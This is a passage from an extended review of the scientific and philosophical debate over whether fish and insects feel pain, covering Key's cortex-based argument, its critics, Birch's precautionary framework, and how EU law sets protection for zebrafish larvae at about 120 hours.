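These results are good evidence that fleeing does not show pain, but much weaker evidence that an intact fish feels none. A person whose spinal cord is cut through still pulls back a burnt foot, which is no reason to think that burns don't hurt other people. The experiment also does not show whether the fish without a forebrain felt the shock, because that depends on whether fish feel with the forebrain or with another part of the brain, which is the question in dispute.

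A rat injected in the paw with dilute formalin, an irritant, shakes and licks the paw and keeps its weight off it. In 1992 Matthies and Franklin cut the connections between the forebrain and the brainstem in some rats, and these rats responded to the injection in the same way. Either this behaviour does not require feeling, or rats feel pain in the brainstem.

Morphine reduced shaking and licking in rats given a sham operation that left their brain connections intact, but not in rats whose forebrain had been disconnected. Key takes this to mean that morphine acts in the forebrain to relieve pain. Other researchers have found that morphine applied directly to parts of the rat's cortex reduces the same behaviour.

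The brainstem can evidently produce the shaking and licking by itself, so in an intact rat morphine must work through a signal that the forebrain sends down to quieten the brainstem. The rat may also feel less pain, but the experiment can't show this. The cut separated the whole forebrain, including the thalamus, from the rest of the brain, so the experiment is weak evidence about the cortex in particular. The work with morphine on the cortex is better evidence for that.

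A similar experiment could show where morphine acts in fish. Researchers would give it to injured trout with and without a forebrain. If it worked only in the intact ones, trout would look much more like rats.

Key also compares how rats and fish learn. Rats with the forebrain cut off cannot learn to avoid shocks, although rats that lose only the cortex can. Intact rats also leave a cold floor at about 16°C, but their brainstem reflexes, such as licking a paw or jumping, do not start until it is below 5°C. To Key, this suggests that a rat's forebrain recognises the cold as a threat before the cold does any damage. Many fish can learn to avoid a shock without a forebrain, so Key thinks their learning is a kind of reflex.

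But fish seem to use the midbrain and hindbrain for something that rats can do only with the forebrain. If one ability can depend on different parts of the brain in different vertebrates, others might too, including the ability to feel pain.

Key's evidence from injured fins has held up less well. He argues that an animal in pain would protect the injury. Fins are among the most sensitive parts of a fish, yet fish that have lost part or all of the tail fin still swim against a current, and farmed fish with fin rot eat and swim normally. In the later tracking study, however, adult zebrafish swam differently for three days after a fin clip.

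### Rose's earlier version

James Rose had made a broader form of the argument more than a decade earlier, in *The Neurobehavioral Nature of Fishes and the Question of Awareness and Pain* (2002). He starts from the same principle, that an animal's abilities depend on the structure of its nervous system. For example, bats that navigate by echo have special areas of cortex for echoes that other mammals lack. People have a great deal of neocortex for their size, most of it "association" cortex, which is not tied to any one sense or to movement. Rose thinks this kind of cortex is the most important for consciousness.

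Rose distinguishes primary consciousness, the moment-to-moment awareness of sensations and emotions, from higher-order consciousness, which includes a sense of oneself and one's past. A fish would need only primary consciousness to feel pain. Rose argues that even this depends on the cortex, because people with extensive damage to it can be awake but aware of nothing. Awareness also requires a working brainstem and thalamus, but Rose says they cannot produce it alone.

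In Rose's account the cortex can do this because it has a huge number of internal connections and enough tissue for different regions to do different things at once. These conditions are looser than Key's. Rose does not mention columns, and it would be hard to say exactly how much cortex is enough. Rose still wants welfare rules to deal with fish's strong stress responses, which can harm the fish without being felt.

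Rose's medical evidence is limited because doctors judge consciousness partly by whether a patient can follow an instruction to do something new, which no rat could do. The patients' brains also developed around a cortex and then lost it, whereas a fish has never had one, so the rest of its brain has never come to depend on it.

### Does human pain depend on the cortex?

Some commentators in *Animal Sentience* disputed Key's account of the human brain. Bjorn Merker, a neuroscientist who has long studied the brain mechanisms of consciousness, accused Key of a "premature commitment to an exclusively corticocentric view" and of misusing the literature.

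Merker's own theory places the core of consciousness in the midbrain, especially in the superior colliculus, as the optic tectum is called in mammals. According to Sasaki (佐々木, 2025), in the philosophy paper *非ヒト動物の痛みをめぐって* (roughly, "On pain in non-human animals"), the main evidence is that children born with severe damage to the cortex often behave as though they are conscious. Sasaki doubts the theory because some of these children still have some cortex, and a person might be able to do some of the same things unconsciously.

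If Merker is right, fish have the relevant structure. Key replies that the tectum does much the same job in fish, frogs, birds and mammals, directing the animal towards things, and that it lacks the wiring to do more. Merker was not satisfied with Key's replies and wrote two more commentaries. The third compares Key's position to a "ramshackle structure gaping with holes".

Adam Shriver, a philosopher then at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Key that the cortex plays a central part in human pain. But in *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, Shriver (2016) distinguishes two meanings of "necessary". Losing a region might stop a person from feeling pain at first, or it might mean the person could never feel pain again, even after the rest of the brain had time to adjust. Shriver thinks the evidence supports only the first, weaker claim, and that Key needs the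 second to rule out pain in animals that never had the region.

Shriver's best evidence is about the insula, which seems to help make pain unpleasant. In the 1980s, Berthier and colleagues described patients who had damage to the insula on one side of the brain and no longer reacted normally to pain. Two later studies, one led by Antonio Damasio and the other by Justin Feinstein, described patients with far more damage, on both sides, who still said they felt pain.

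Key objected that some of the insula might have survived in those patients, and that nobody had scanned their brains during pain to check. Shriver points out that Starr and colleagues (2009) had done such scans on patients with insula damage on one side. The scans showed no activity in the insula on either side, yet the patients could still say how strong and how unpleasant a painful stimulus was. Two other areas of the cortex were more active than usual. Shriver thinks the patients' brains had reorganised, which could also explain why only some patients with insula damage lose part of their pain.

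Both areas that seem to have taken over are in the cortex, so Key can reply that pain needs some cortex even if it does not need any particular part. Brown and Key (2021) similarly argue in *Is absence of evidence of pain ever evidence of absence?* that these studies are inconclusive because the patients had only partial damage to the regions that matter for pain. They seem to be right. Refuting Key's second step would require an adult who had lost the whole cortex and could still report pain, and such a person could probably not report anything.

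Shriver also cites evidence from behaviour. Researchers who test painkillers have found that a drug's effect on reflexes, such as a flick of the tail, is a poor predictor of whether it will help people. A better test is whether an animal learns to avoid a place where it was hurt. Rats with damage to the cingulate or insula still react when hurt but no longer avoid the place, much as people on morphine sometimes say they still feel a pain but no longer mind it. Fish, reptiles and birds can learn to avoid such a place. Shriver concludes that some other part of their brains probably does what the cingulate and insula do in mammals.

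Shriver has found that learning to avoid a place depends on the unpleasantness of pain in rats, and fish learn to do this too. But animals may learn it in more than one way, and a rat without a cortex can still learn to avoid a shock. Shriver accepts that some learning happens without awareness, and suggests looking at the kinds that people manage only when they are aware of the connection, such as learning that a signal predicts a shock when there is a gap between the two.

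Specialists on the human brain also disagree about whether pain requires the cortex. Damasio and Damasio (2016), in *Pain and other feelings in animals*, wrote that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex. Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, call the cortical view "nearly axiomatic" but gather evidence against it. They trace this view to the enormous expansion of the cortex in primates and to the finding that stimulating a sensory area produces the matching sensation.

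Haikonen (2016), in *On the sentience of fish*, adds that the areas on Key's list are active during pain but also at other times. Some or all of them might be responding to a pain that arises somewhere else. Haikonen argues that nobody can say the mechanism is too big or complicated for a fish, because nobody knows how any brain produces pain.

### Could something else do the same work?

Most of the dispute is about Key's third step, which infers what any vertebrate would need to feel pain from what humans use to feel it. A reader could accept that human pain happens in the cortex and still reject this step.

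Elwood (2016) compared pain with sight in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*. He pointed out that many kinds of animals see well with eyes and nervous systems completely different from ours, so lacking a human visual system does not make an animal blind. Dinets (2016) had already raised a similar objection in *No cortex, no cry*, noting that crickets can hear without human ears. Godfrey-Smith (2016) made the general point that finding the neural basis of pain in one animal but not in another does not show that the second feels no pain.

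Key answered several such analogies in the first reply. Key responded to the remark that bats fly without feathers by saying that one first has to work out how feathers make flight possible, and then find the parts of a bat that do the same thing. Likewise, anyone who thinks that a fish's brainstem does the work of the cortex should say which circuits do it and how, which none of the commentators had done. Futurum Careers' *Animals in pain*, an article for students, makes the same argument with butterfly and bird wings, which evolved separately but both work because they rely on the same laws of aerodynamics.

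Nobody can yet provide what Key asks for. Engineers can recognise a wing on an insect because they know why wings work, but nobody knows why activity in the cortex feels like anything, so nobody knows what the equivalent in a fish would look like. Elwood's analogy is also limited. We know that octopuses see because they can find and recognise things, whereas the two sides disagree about how to interpret what a fish does when harmed. The analogy therefore shows that a different structure could produce pain, but not that one does so in fish.

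Georg Striedter, who studies brain evolution, wrote in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain* (Striedter, 2016) that other scientists had looked at essentially the same data as Key and reached the opposite conclusion. He also argued that matching parts of the brain can do different jobs in different species. A fish can swim without its telencephalon, but a monkey with a damaged motor cortex is paralysed. So lower parts of the brain might do more in fish than in people, and might produce pain there.

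Key replied that the circuits for walking and swimming are indeed very similar across vertebrates. A dog or cat whose spinal cord is cut off from its brain can make walking movements if a harness holds it up. But vertebrates differ in how much control the higher parts of the brain have over the lower ones.

Key is right about the circuits, but the reply does not remove Striedter's objection. The cortex has become essential to movement in monkeys, while fish move without it. The same could have happened with pain. The ability to feel would then predate the cortex and have come to depend on it only in mammals. The human evidence would be the same in that case as it would be if pain had originated in the cortex.

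Victoria Braithwaite, who worked on the first trout study, and the philosopher Paula Droege rejected Key's conclusion for three reasons. They argued that human structures may not be the only ones that can produce conscious pain, that any argument about pain has to start from a theory of consciousness, and that fish pass one of Key's own tests because they stop doing some normal things after an injury.

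Key replied that this misread the article, which had cited such tests to show that they are inadequate. A rodent whose spinal cord is cut off from its brain can learn to hold its leg in a position that avoids a shock, and few people would say that its spinal cord is in pain. Key also noted that Braithwaite and Droege accept the part of the theory that says consciousness requires the brain to combine information from many regions and amplify some of it. In Key's view, they then simply assume that a fish's brain can do this. The criticism is fair, although Key's own evidence that it can't comes from a few anatomical studies.

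In *Why babies do not feel pain*, the Swiss fish disease specialist Helmut Segner (2016) recalls that scientists once concluded that newborn babies could not feel pain because their nerves had little myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals. More recent studies with new methods have found that babies can perceive pain from at least 35 to 37 weeks after conception. Segner adds that experiments earlier in the twentieth century had led researchers to place human pain in the thalamus, which fish also have.

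In the case of the babies, scientists wrongly assumed that pain could not exist without a feature that adults have. Arguments like Key's can fail in this way, but the case does not refute him, because newborn babies have a cortex with layers, areas and maps.

The second reply, *Falsifying the null hypothesis that "fish do not feel pain"* (Key, 2016), followed responses from Segner, Elwood, Shriver and about a dozen others. Key warned readers not to judge the question by how many people took each side, since "science does not prevail by popular opinion". He also compared explanations that don't specify a mechanism to the old belief in a life force.

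### When a failed search counts as evidence

Key later worked on the logic of the argument with Deborah Brown, a philosopher at the same university. Brown and Key show that absence of evidence is evidence of absence in many ordinary cases, contrary to a slogan their opponents often use. If you look for your keys on the bookshelf and don't see them, you can conclude they aren't there. Astronomers once searched for a planet called Vulcan, which would have explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They couldn't find it, and were right to conclude that it didn't exist.

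In both cases, the thing would have shown up if it had been there, and the search was good enough. Brown and Key apply the same test to fish. If fish could feel pain, a diligent search would probably find circuits in their brains that perform the necessary computations, so if such a search has found none, fish probably do not feel pain. Brown and Key write that they are defending only the form of this argument and that biologists must settle whether it works for fish.

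Anatomists know the brains of a few fish species fairly well, so the search for a pain circuit may be good enough. The other condition, knowing what to look for, is harder to meet because nobody knows what a pain circuit would look like in an animal with no cortex. Brown and Key accept that different structures may be able to produce the same feeling, but they think assuming this at every level of description begs the question. They would look for shared information-processing tasks, where a common pattern is more likely. If biologists could agree on a list of those tasks, the search would be a real test, and Key's clause about counterparts would have a definite meaning.

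Sasaki thinks that both sides face a problem. Key's critics hold that something other than a cortex can produce pain. A frog without a head will still wipe acid off its back, and nematode worms learn to avoid things that harm them, but few of the critics want to say that these animals are in pain. The critics therefore need a requirement that fish meet and headless frogs do not, such as having a brain. Studies of people can't establish that requirement because the people in them have a cortex, and studies of animals can establish it only if we already know which animals feel pain.

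The sceptics face a similar problem. If feeling pain requires exactly the brain structures humans have, no other animal qualifies, not even a chimpanzee. If similar structures are enough, someone has to decide how similar, and we can't check that decision because other animals cannot tell us what they feel. Key counts mammals as similar enough, and also birds, although their neurons are arranged in clusters where mammals have layers. A fish's brain may be too different by that standard, but nobody has shown where the limit should be.

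## The precautionary view and the comparison with insects

Fishing crews, fish farmers, laboratories and their regulators have to decide how to treat fish before this dispute is settled. On the precautionary view, if the evidence makes pain in fish a serious possibility, that is reason enough to take some care, just as someone who smells gas opens a window before finding the leak.

### Acting under doubt

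Among the commentators on Key's 2016 article, the philosopher Robert Jones made this case most directly. In *Fish sentience and the precautionary principle* (2016), he argued that while scientists disagree, it is more prudent to assume that fish are sentient and to set welfare policy accordingly. Key had warned that this could have "catastrophic effects", such as misguided approaches to fish welfare and losses for the fishing industry. Jones replied that precaution requires weighing the possible harm against the cost and feasibility of each measure.

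To show how large the harm could be, Jones cites an estimate that people catch between 970 billion and 2.7 trillion wild fish a year. Jones says this is at least twelve times the human population, but even the lower figure is more than a hundred times as large. Jones also cites a forecast that fisheries will collapse by 2048, but that would be a reason to fish less even if fish felt nothing.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out* (2016), argued that the nature of suffering obliges us to allow for it wherever doubt remains, and that if fish can feel anything at all, they can feel pain. The philosophers Knutsson and Munthe, in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, appeal to character instead. They think a decent person pays attention to how an animal fares, and treats it with care, even when its sentience is uncertain.

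None of these arguments sets a threshold for how much doubt is enough to justify protecting an animal. Regulators need one, because someone can always doubt that a snail, or even a cabbage, feels nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) proposed that lawmakers should protect a whole order of animals, such as the beetles, once sound experiments had found one credible sign of sentience in one of its species. Some commentators thought this threshold was far too low, because an animal might learn to avoid a shock, or respond to morphine, without feeling anything.

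### Sentience candidates and the New York Declaration

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) replaced that rule with two categories. An animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to show what might harm the animal and how to prevent it. An "investigation priority" does not meet this standard, but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

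Calling an animal a sentience candidate starts a discussion about which precautions are proportionate, but doesn't by itself ban anything. Birch would have citizens' panels hold that discussion. They would ask whether a measure is acceptable in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than it needs to, and fits with how society treats similar risks.

Birch regards all adult vertebrates as candidates for sentience. For bony fish such as trout and zebrafish, whose group contains about 96% of fish species, Birch relies on both anatomy and behaviour, including that of the goldfish that weighed food against shocks. There is little behavioural evidence for sharks, rays and lampreys, so Birch relies on the midbrain structures that Merker thinks are enough for sentience. Jaak Panksepp, another neuroscientist who traced feeling to old, deep parts of the brain, remained agnostic about fish.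 He wanted to see researchers evoke recognisable emotional behaviour in fish by electrically stimulating those parts, which nobody had done.

Birch classes fish larvae, unlike adult fish, as investigation priorities because he thinks scientists know too little about when the midbrain mechanisms start working in a young fish. The case for precaution is therefore weaker for a five-day-old zebrafish than for an adult.

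Birch thinks Sneddon's phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" overstates the evidence, and that Key's flat denial relies too heavily on one theory of consciousness. Birch also dislikes the label "sentience denier", which some welfare scientists have used for the sceptics. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends dropping the question "Is it sentient?" and asking whether an animal is a candidate, a priority or neither.

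In April 2024 Birch and the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo launched a similar short public statement, the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. Its signatories hold that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, octopuses and crabs. They write that where this possibility exists, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

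Forty researchers signed the declaration at the start, including Seth, Elwood and Godfrey-Smith, and about 480 had signed by the end of that year. Recent experiments had encouraged them. Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, try to scrape off a mark they have seen on themselves in a mirror, and zebrafish keep inspecting new objects without any reward. The wording is still mild, because a "realistic possibility" can be well below an even chance. Someone could sign while believing that fish probably feel nothing.

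### The burden of proof and the cost of being wrong

Key's third reply to the commentators, *Burden of proof lies with proposer of celestial teapot hypothesis* (Key, 2016), borrowed an example from Bertrand Russell, who imagined a teapot in space to show that whoever proposes such a thing has to supply the evidence for it. On this view, sceptics don't have to refute fish pain, because the people who believe in it must prove it.

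Key thinks those who argue that fish feel pain have offered only weak arguments. Some cannot imagine how an animal could survive without pain, so they suppose that pain evolved early and that fish must have it. Others infer intelligence from complex behaviour, and pain from intelligence. Key says that when the evidence rules out the forebrain as the source of pain, they attribute it to the brainstem instead.

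Safina (2016), in *Fish pain's burden of proof*, argued that those who say fish differ from mammals in their capacity for pain have to show it, because a null hypothesis normally assumes no difference. Jones (2017), in *The precautionary principle*, also argued against placing the burden of proof on those who claim sentience.

Arguing over the null hypothesis settles little, because neither choice adds any evidence. The teapot is also a poor comparison, because nothing suggests that there is a teapot in space, whereas an injured zebrafish will enter a tank it dislikes to reach a painkiller. Burden of proof is a sensible rule for deciding what scientists may announce as a finding, but a regulator who waits for proof is also making a decision, and fish suffer if that decision is wrong.

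The sceptics have a better argument about the harm done by false positives, meaning the protection of animals that feel nothing. Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues, in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes*, want a high standard of evidence for any legally required welfare measure, arguing that food supplies and human welfare are at stake as well as fish welfare. Sneddon, Wolfenden and colleagues, in *Ample evidence for fish sentience and pain*, reply that accepting fish sentience would not harm the industries concerned. That surely depends on the measure. Stunning farmed fish before slaughter adds a step, but closing a fishery could cost a town its income.

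In The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objects that the Declaration is about felt experience, while the evidence behind it is mostly about flexible behaviour, which can occur without felt experience. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess what is there and avoid obstacles. Headless insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Lau adds that statements about fish sentience have reportedly made some research harder to fund, and fears that serious scientists will stop respecting the field.

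Birch told Lau that felt experience and the capacity for flexible behaviour might turn out to be the same thing, or closely related. Lau's examples do show that no single behaviour proves feeling, but for fish the signatories claimed only a realistic possibility. Lau's complaint is stronger against the claim of "strong scientific support" for birds and mammals, because some researchers have doubts even about rodents. The philosopher Ben-Yami objects that animals obviously see, hear and have sensations, so we already have a reason to treat them humanely, and a declaration based on a confused idea of consciousness adds nothing to it.

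Wrongly treating an emulation as sentient could also harm animals. If researchers refused to run an emulated fish because it might suffer, they might go on experimenting on live ones. Birch accepts that emulated brains could replace some animal experiments, and warns that concern for machines that feel nothing could draw attention away from sentient animals. But an emulation is easy to run many times, so a laboratory that wrongly dismissed the risk could cause far more suffering than it would by experimenting on a tank of fish.

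### The case for insects

Accepting the precautionary view makes it harder to argue that risk jumps at the first vertebrate. If precaution requires only a realistic possibility of sentience, the fruit fly already qualifies according to Birch and the signatories of the Declaration, and researchers expect to emulate its brain before the fish's.

For most of the twentieth century, entomologists thought that insects felt no pain. Birch quotes the best-known statement of this view, a 1984 review by C. H. Eisemann and colleagues. They described a locust that kept eating while being eaten by a mantis, and insects that put their full weight on a crushed foot. They knew of no insect that limped or protected an injury. These observations closely resemble Rose's examples of fish that eat soon after surgery.

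Part of the 1984 case no longer holds. Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* reports that the reviewers thought insects had no nociceptors, but later researchers have found several kinds. Birch adds that control of an insect's responses might be local, with clusters of nerve cells in the abdomen responding to injuries there. The brain might then register other threats even if it never registered a crushed foot. Even V. B. Wigglesworth, another of the old sceptics, was sure that insects could feel pain from heat, and perhaps from electric shocks.

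The main modern review uses eight criteria that Birch's team drew up for a British government study of octopuses and crabs. The first four are about the nervous system, and cover whether the animal has nociceptors, whether it has brain regions that combine information, whether the two are connected, and whether anaesthetics or painkillers change its response to harm. The other four are whether it trades off harm against reward, protects an injury in a flexible way, learns in more than the simplest ways, and seeks out painkillers when hurt. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* that each criterion an animal meets makes pain more likely.

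*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the list to six orders of insects, drawing on more than 300 studies. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight criteria. The British study had found that octopuses met at least seven, and it led to their protection, along with that of crabs and lobsters, under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The review found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, though for many insects nobody has run the tests.

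At least one experiment in trout, goldfish or zebrafish supports each of the eight criteria. By this count, fish have a small lead over the fly. But the count treats very different studies as equal, so it helps to compare the two animals on the evidence that matters most.

### Flies and fish compared

Some insects trade off harm against reward. Birch describes an experiment in which Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders on heat pads. The bees accepted a hotter pad when they expected sweeter sugar water there. Similarly, Kaun, Azanchi and colleagues (2011), in *A Drosophila model for alcohol reward*, found that fruit flies would cross an electrified surface to reach a smell they had learned to associate with alcohol. As evidence of trade-offs, these results are about as good as those from goldfish, which risk a stronger shock when they are hungrier.

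The evidence from injuries used to clearly favour fish over insects, because trout rub an acid-injected lip for a long time. But bees have since shown similar behaviour. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, touched one antenna with a heated probe, and the bees then groomed that antenna more than the other. Injuries can also have lasting effects in fruit flies. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization in Drosophila*, amputated one leg from each fly and let the wound heal. The flies then tried to escape from warmth that intact flies tolerated. Inhibitory cells in the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of the spinal cord, had died. But a change in the nerve cord can alter an animal's responses without any feeling, as in people whose spinal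 injuries leave them with strong reflexes.

The evidence from painkillers separates fish from insects most clearly. Morphine acts on opioid receptors, which fish share with people and insects lack. So when morphine calms a trout, it is probably acting on the same kind of system as in a human patient. Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, gave injured bees a choice between sugar water with and without morphine. The injured bees did not shift towards the morphine. Morphine may have been the wrong drug to test, but insects are still left without a result like that of the injured zebrafish, which itself comes from a single experiment.

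The brain can also turn nociception up or down. Mammals do this through signals from the brain to the spinal cord, and something similar may explain why stressed zebrafish stop responding to painful treatment. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka (2022), in *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, argue that insects probably have such control too, and that they use other signalling molecules in place of opioids. If so, a fly's response to harm is more than a fixed reflex, but this would not show that the fly feels the harm, because a brain can suppress a signal it never experiences.

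Birch thinks tests of pain may not suit insects well, and also considers signs of mood and attention. In one test, researchers teach an animal that one colour means reward and another means punishment, then show it a colour in between. Animals in a bad state tend to treat the ambiguous colour as a sign of punishment. Mammals, bees and fruit flies all do this. In 2022 Grover and colleagues showed that fruit flies can learn that a sight predicts an event even when there is a gap between the two, and that a distraction during the gap disrupts the learning. People seem to need awareness for some learning of this kind. Researchers have not yet shown that flies can time their response to the event, which is an important part of the human version.

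*Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a reply to Birch's book, argues that the law should use the eight criteria to decide whether an animal's welfare is at stake, and then use a broader description of its experience to decide what else it needs.

Sceptics dispute the evidence for pain in insects, as they do for fish. *Do insects feel pain?* reports no known neural or behavioural sign of the emotional part of pain in insects, and notes that some robots show more human-like pain behaviour than insects do. Robots are a weak counterexample, because engineers designed them to look as though they are in pain, whereas nobody designed a bee to groom a burnt antenna. But a simulated animal might likewise guard an injury only because a programmer wrote a rule for it.

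The evidence on the eight criteria is also weaker for beetles than for flies, partly because fewer people have studied beetles. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, point out that lawmakers usually extend results from a few model species to a whole class of animals, to follow precedent, stay consistent and keep laws simple. This hardly matters for emulation, because the fruit fly is one of the model species.

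### What being a vertebrate adds

The behavioural evidence for pain is only slightly stronger in adult fish than in flies. The larger difference in the evidence comes from fish being more closely related to us. The last common ancestor of fish and mammals was already a vertebrate, and its descendants kept much of its brain structure. According to Birch, all fish have a brainstem, a hypothalamus (which regulates hunger, stress and hormones), an optic tectum and basal ganglia (which help select actions). Even lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours before vertebrates had jaws, have versions of these parts. Fish also have a periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area that helps control both defensive behaviour and pain in mammals, and its organisation is similar in both groups.

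Two more parts of the fish brain are relevant to unpleasant feelings. The habenula is a small structure that becomes active in mammals when something turns out worse than expected. Adult zebrafish have one, and they need its connections to learn to escape a shock that follows a warning signal. Bony fish also have a region of the pallium that many anatomists match with the mammalian amygdala, which is involved in fear. Goldfish with damage to this region are poor at learning to avoid shocks.

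Shared brain structures strengthen the inference from behaviour. If a person and a fish both avoid something harmful, and both use a habenula to do it, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the system from a common ancestor, so it may feel the same to both. The last common ancestor of people and flies was probably a small worm-like animal, and we can mostly only guess what its nervous system was like. If that animal could not feel pain, any pain flies feel must have evolved separately from ours.

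Several of Key's critics think separate evolution is quite likely. Mather (2016), in *An invertebrate perspective on pain*, argues that protecting the body matters so much to any animal that mechanisms for it should have evolved many times. Her best example is the octopus, whose brain has an entirely different plan. After researchers crushed one arm, octopuses groomed it for the first 10 to 20 minutes and then held it close to the body, and half of them curled other arms around it. If such behaviour can evolve without a vertebrate brain, a vertebrate brain is weaker evidence that an animal feels pain, although only the behaviour may have evolved twice.

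The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that the vertebrate midbrain produces experience because it builds a model of the moving body, its surroundings and its needs, and uses the model to decide what to do next. They think the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, does the same job. Birch uses their work in an argument from consistency. If lampreys and sharks are sentience candidates because of midbrain structures that scientists have connected with sentience in only a few species, then all adult insects should be candidates because of the central complex. Birch admits that another panel might prefer to achieve consistency by demoting the lampreys instead.

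The argument works only if sentience depends on the general kind of computation a brain performs, not on the details of its cells. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to expect the risk to jump at the first vertebrate, and good reason to think that a computer model could feel. Someone who thinks the biological details matter can consider fish much more likely than flies to be sentient, because fish share those details with us. But on that view, an emulation that omits them is less likely to feel anything, whether it models a fish or a fly. Key holds that sentience requires something like a cortex, so on his view the shared midbrain is not evidence of sentience.

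Birch thinks that a complete emulation should count as a sentience candidate if it shows the behaviour that made the original animal one. The adult fruit fly is a candidate, but the nematode worm is only an investigation priority, and so would its emulation be. Surprisingly, the larval zebrafish is also an investigation priority, although it is a vertebrate, because nobody knows when a young fish's midbrain starts to do what an adult's does.

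## Where the law starts to protect a zebrafish

A laboratory inspector has to decide now whether an experiment on fish larvae needs a permit, even though Birch can leave larvae in a category for further research. European law bases that decision on the fish's stage of development. Adult fish get full protection, embryos get very little, and the change comes when a larva can find its own food. The sceptics and their opponents disagree about which brains can feel, but European lawmakers assumed that fish matter and had to choose when in a fish's life that starts.

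### What the Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* sets the rules for animal experiments. It applies to live cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and live non-human vertebrates. Under Article 1(3), the vertebrates include "independently feeding larval forms" and mammalian fetuses in the last third of their normal development.

The law counts anything a researcher does to a protected animal as a "procedure" if it may cause at least as much pain or distress as a vet's needle. Researchers may carry out procedures only as part of an authorised project. They must normally use anaesthesia or painkillers, and must classify each procedure by severity. A zebrafish has almost none of these safeguards until a single point in its development, when it gains them all.

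Article 1(4) extends the Directive to younger animals if the researchers mean to let them live past the threshold and the procedure is likely to cause them pain, distress or lasting harm after that. For example, if a toxicologist puts two-day-old zebrafish embryos in a chemical that deforms the spine and kills them all at four days, the Directive doesn't apply. If some are to live to ten days, and the deformity is likely to hurt them by then, it applies from the start. Anything the embryo might feel at two days doesn't affect whether the Directive applies.

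Under Article 13(2), researchers choosing between procedures must prefer those that use the fewest animals, cause the least pain, and involve the animals "with the lowest capacity to experience pain". The last requirement fits the view that feeling comes in degrees much better than Article 1(3) does, but the Directive has no scale for ranking animals, and the preferences can conflict. A drug test might need 40 mice or 2,000 larvae, and the article doesn't help a committee decide how many larvae are worth one mouse.

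An EU directive opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers give their reasons. Recital 8 of the Directive justifies including cephalopods by citing scientific evidence that they can experience pain. Recital 9 justifies including mammalian fetuses by citing evidence that in the last third of development they are "at an increased risk of experiencing pain, suffering and distress". Article 1(4) is based on a further point in Recital 9, that procedures on younger embryos and fetuses could lead to pain later if the animals live on.

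None of the 56 recitals explains why the protection of larvae starts when they begin to feed independently. Recital 6 refers to new knowledge about animals' capacity to sense and express pain, and recital 12 states that people should always treat animals as sentient creatures, but neither mentions larvae. The lawmakers did tie the other age limit in Article 1(3), the one for mammals, to pain.

### How feeding became 120 hours

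Before the Directive, British law already protected fish, amphibians and the common octopus from the time they could feed independently, according to *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments* (Strähle and colleagues, 2012). The paper also describes the European Food Safety Authority's advice to the Commission, which already used different tests for mammals and fish. For mammals, the authority looked for the stage at which there is a risk of poor welfare, and put it at the last third of development in the womb. For fish, it used the stage at which the animal can feed itself and no longer depends on the yolk.

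Strähle and colleagues found that national and regional authorities varied widely in how they interpreted "independently feeding". This affected laboratories because some tests of drugs and chemicals use larvae up to 120 hours after fertilisation. If those larvae were already feeding independently, the tests were legally animal experiments and needed authorisation; otherwise, researchers could count the tests as a replacement for animal experiments.

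Because hatching times vary so much, Strähle and colleagues looked instead at how much yolk was left, whether the digestive tract and swim bladder had developed, how well the larvae swam and whether they took in food. By 120 hours the yolk is running out, the larvae swim more, and most can hunt for the first time. Strähle and colleagues judged that larvae at this age met most of the criteria and concluded that the law should cover zebrafish from then on.

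The conclusion was convenient for the tests that prompted the review, because the law does not cover a test that ends at 120 hours. But it also agrees with what other biologists have found about the larva's gut and its first attempts to catch prey, so there is little reason to think it was chosen for convenience. All the criteria concern eating and swimming, though, and a reviewer who wanted to know when a larva starts to feel pain would have used different ones.

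The five-day figure later became part of a rule for counting animals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020) sets out how member states must report the number of animals their laboratories use. They must start reporting fish once the gut is "open end to end" and the animals would ordinarily be eating. The German text, *Durchführungsbeschluss (EU) 2020/569 der Kommission* (2020), requires a digestive tract that works, and a gut can be open before it can digest anything. The difference hardly matters for zebrafish, because both texts also require laboratories that keep their larvae at about 28°C to report them at five days after fertilisation.

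Under the same decision, cephalopods count as feeding independently immediately after hatching. The law therefore protects an octopus as soon as it hatches, but a zebrafish only about two days after hatching.

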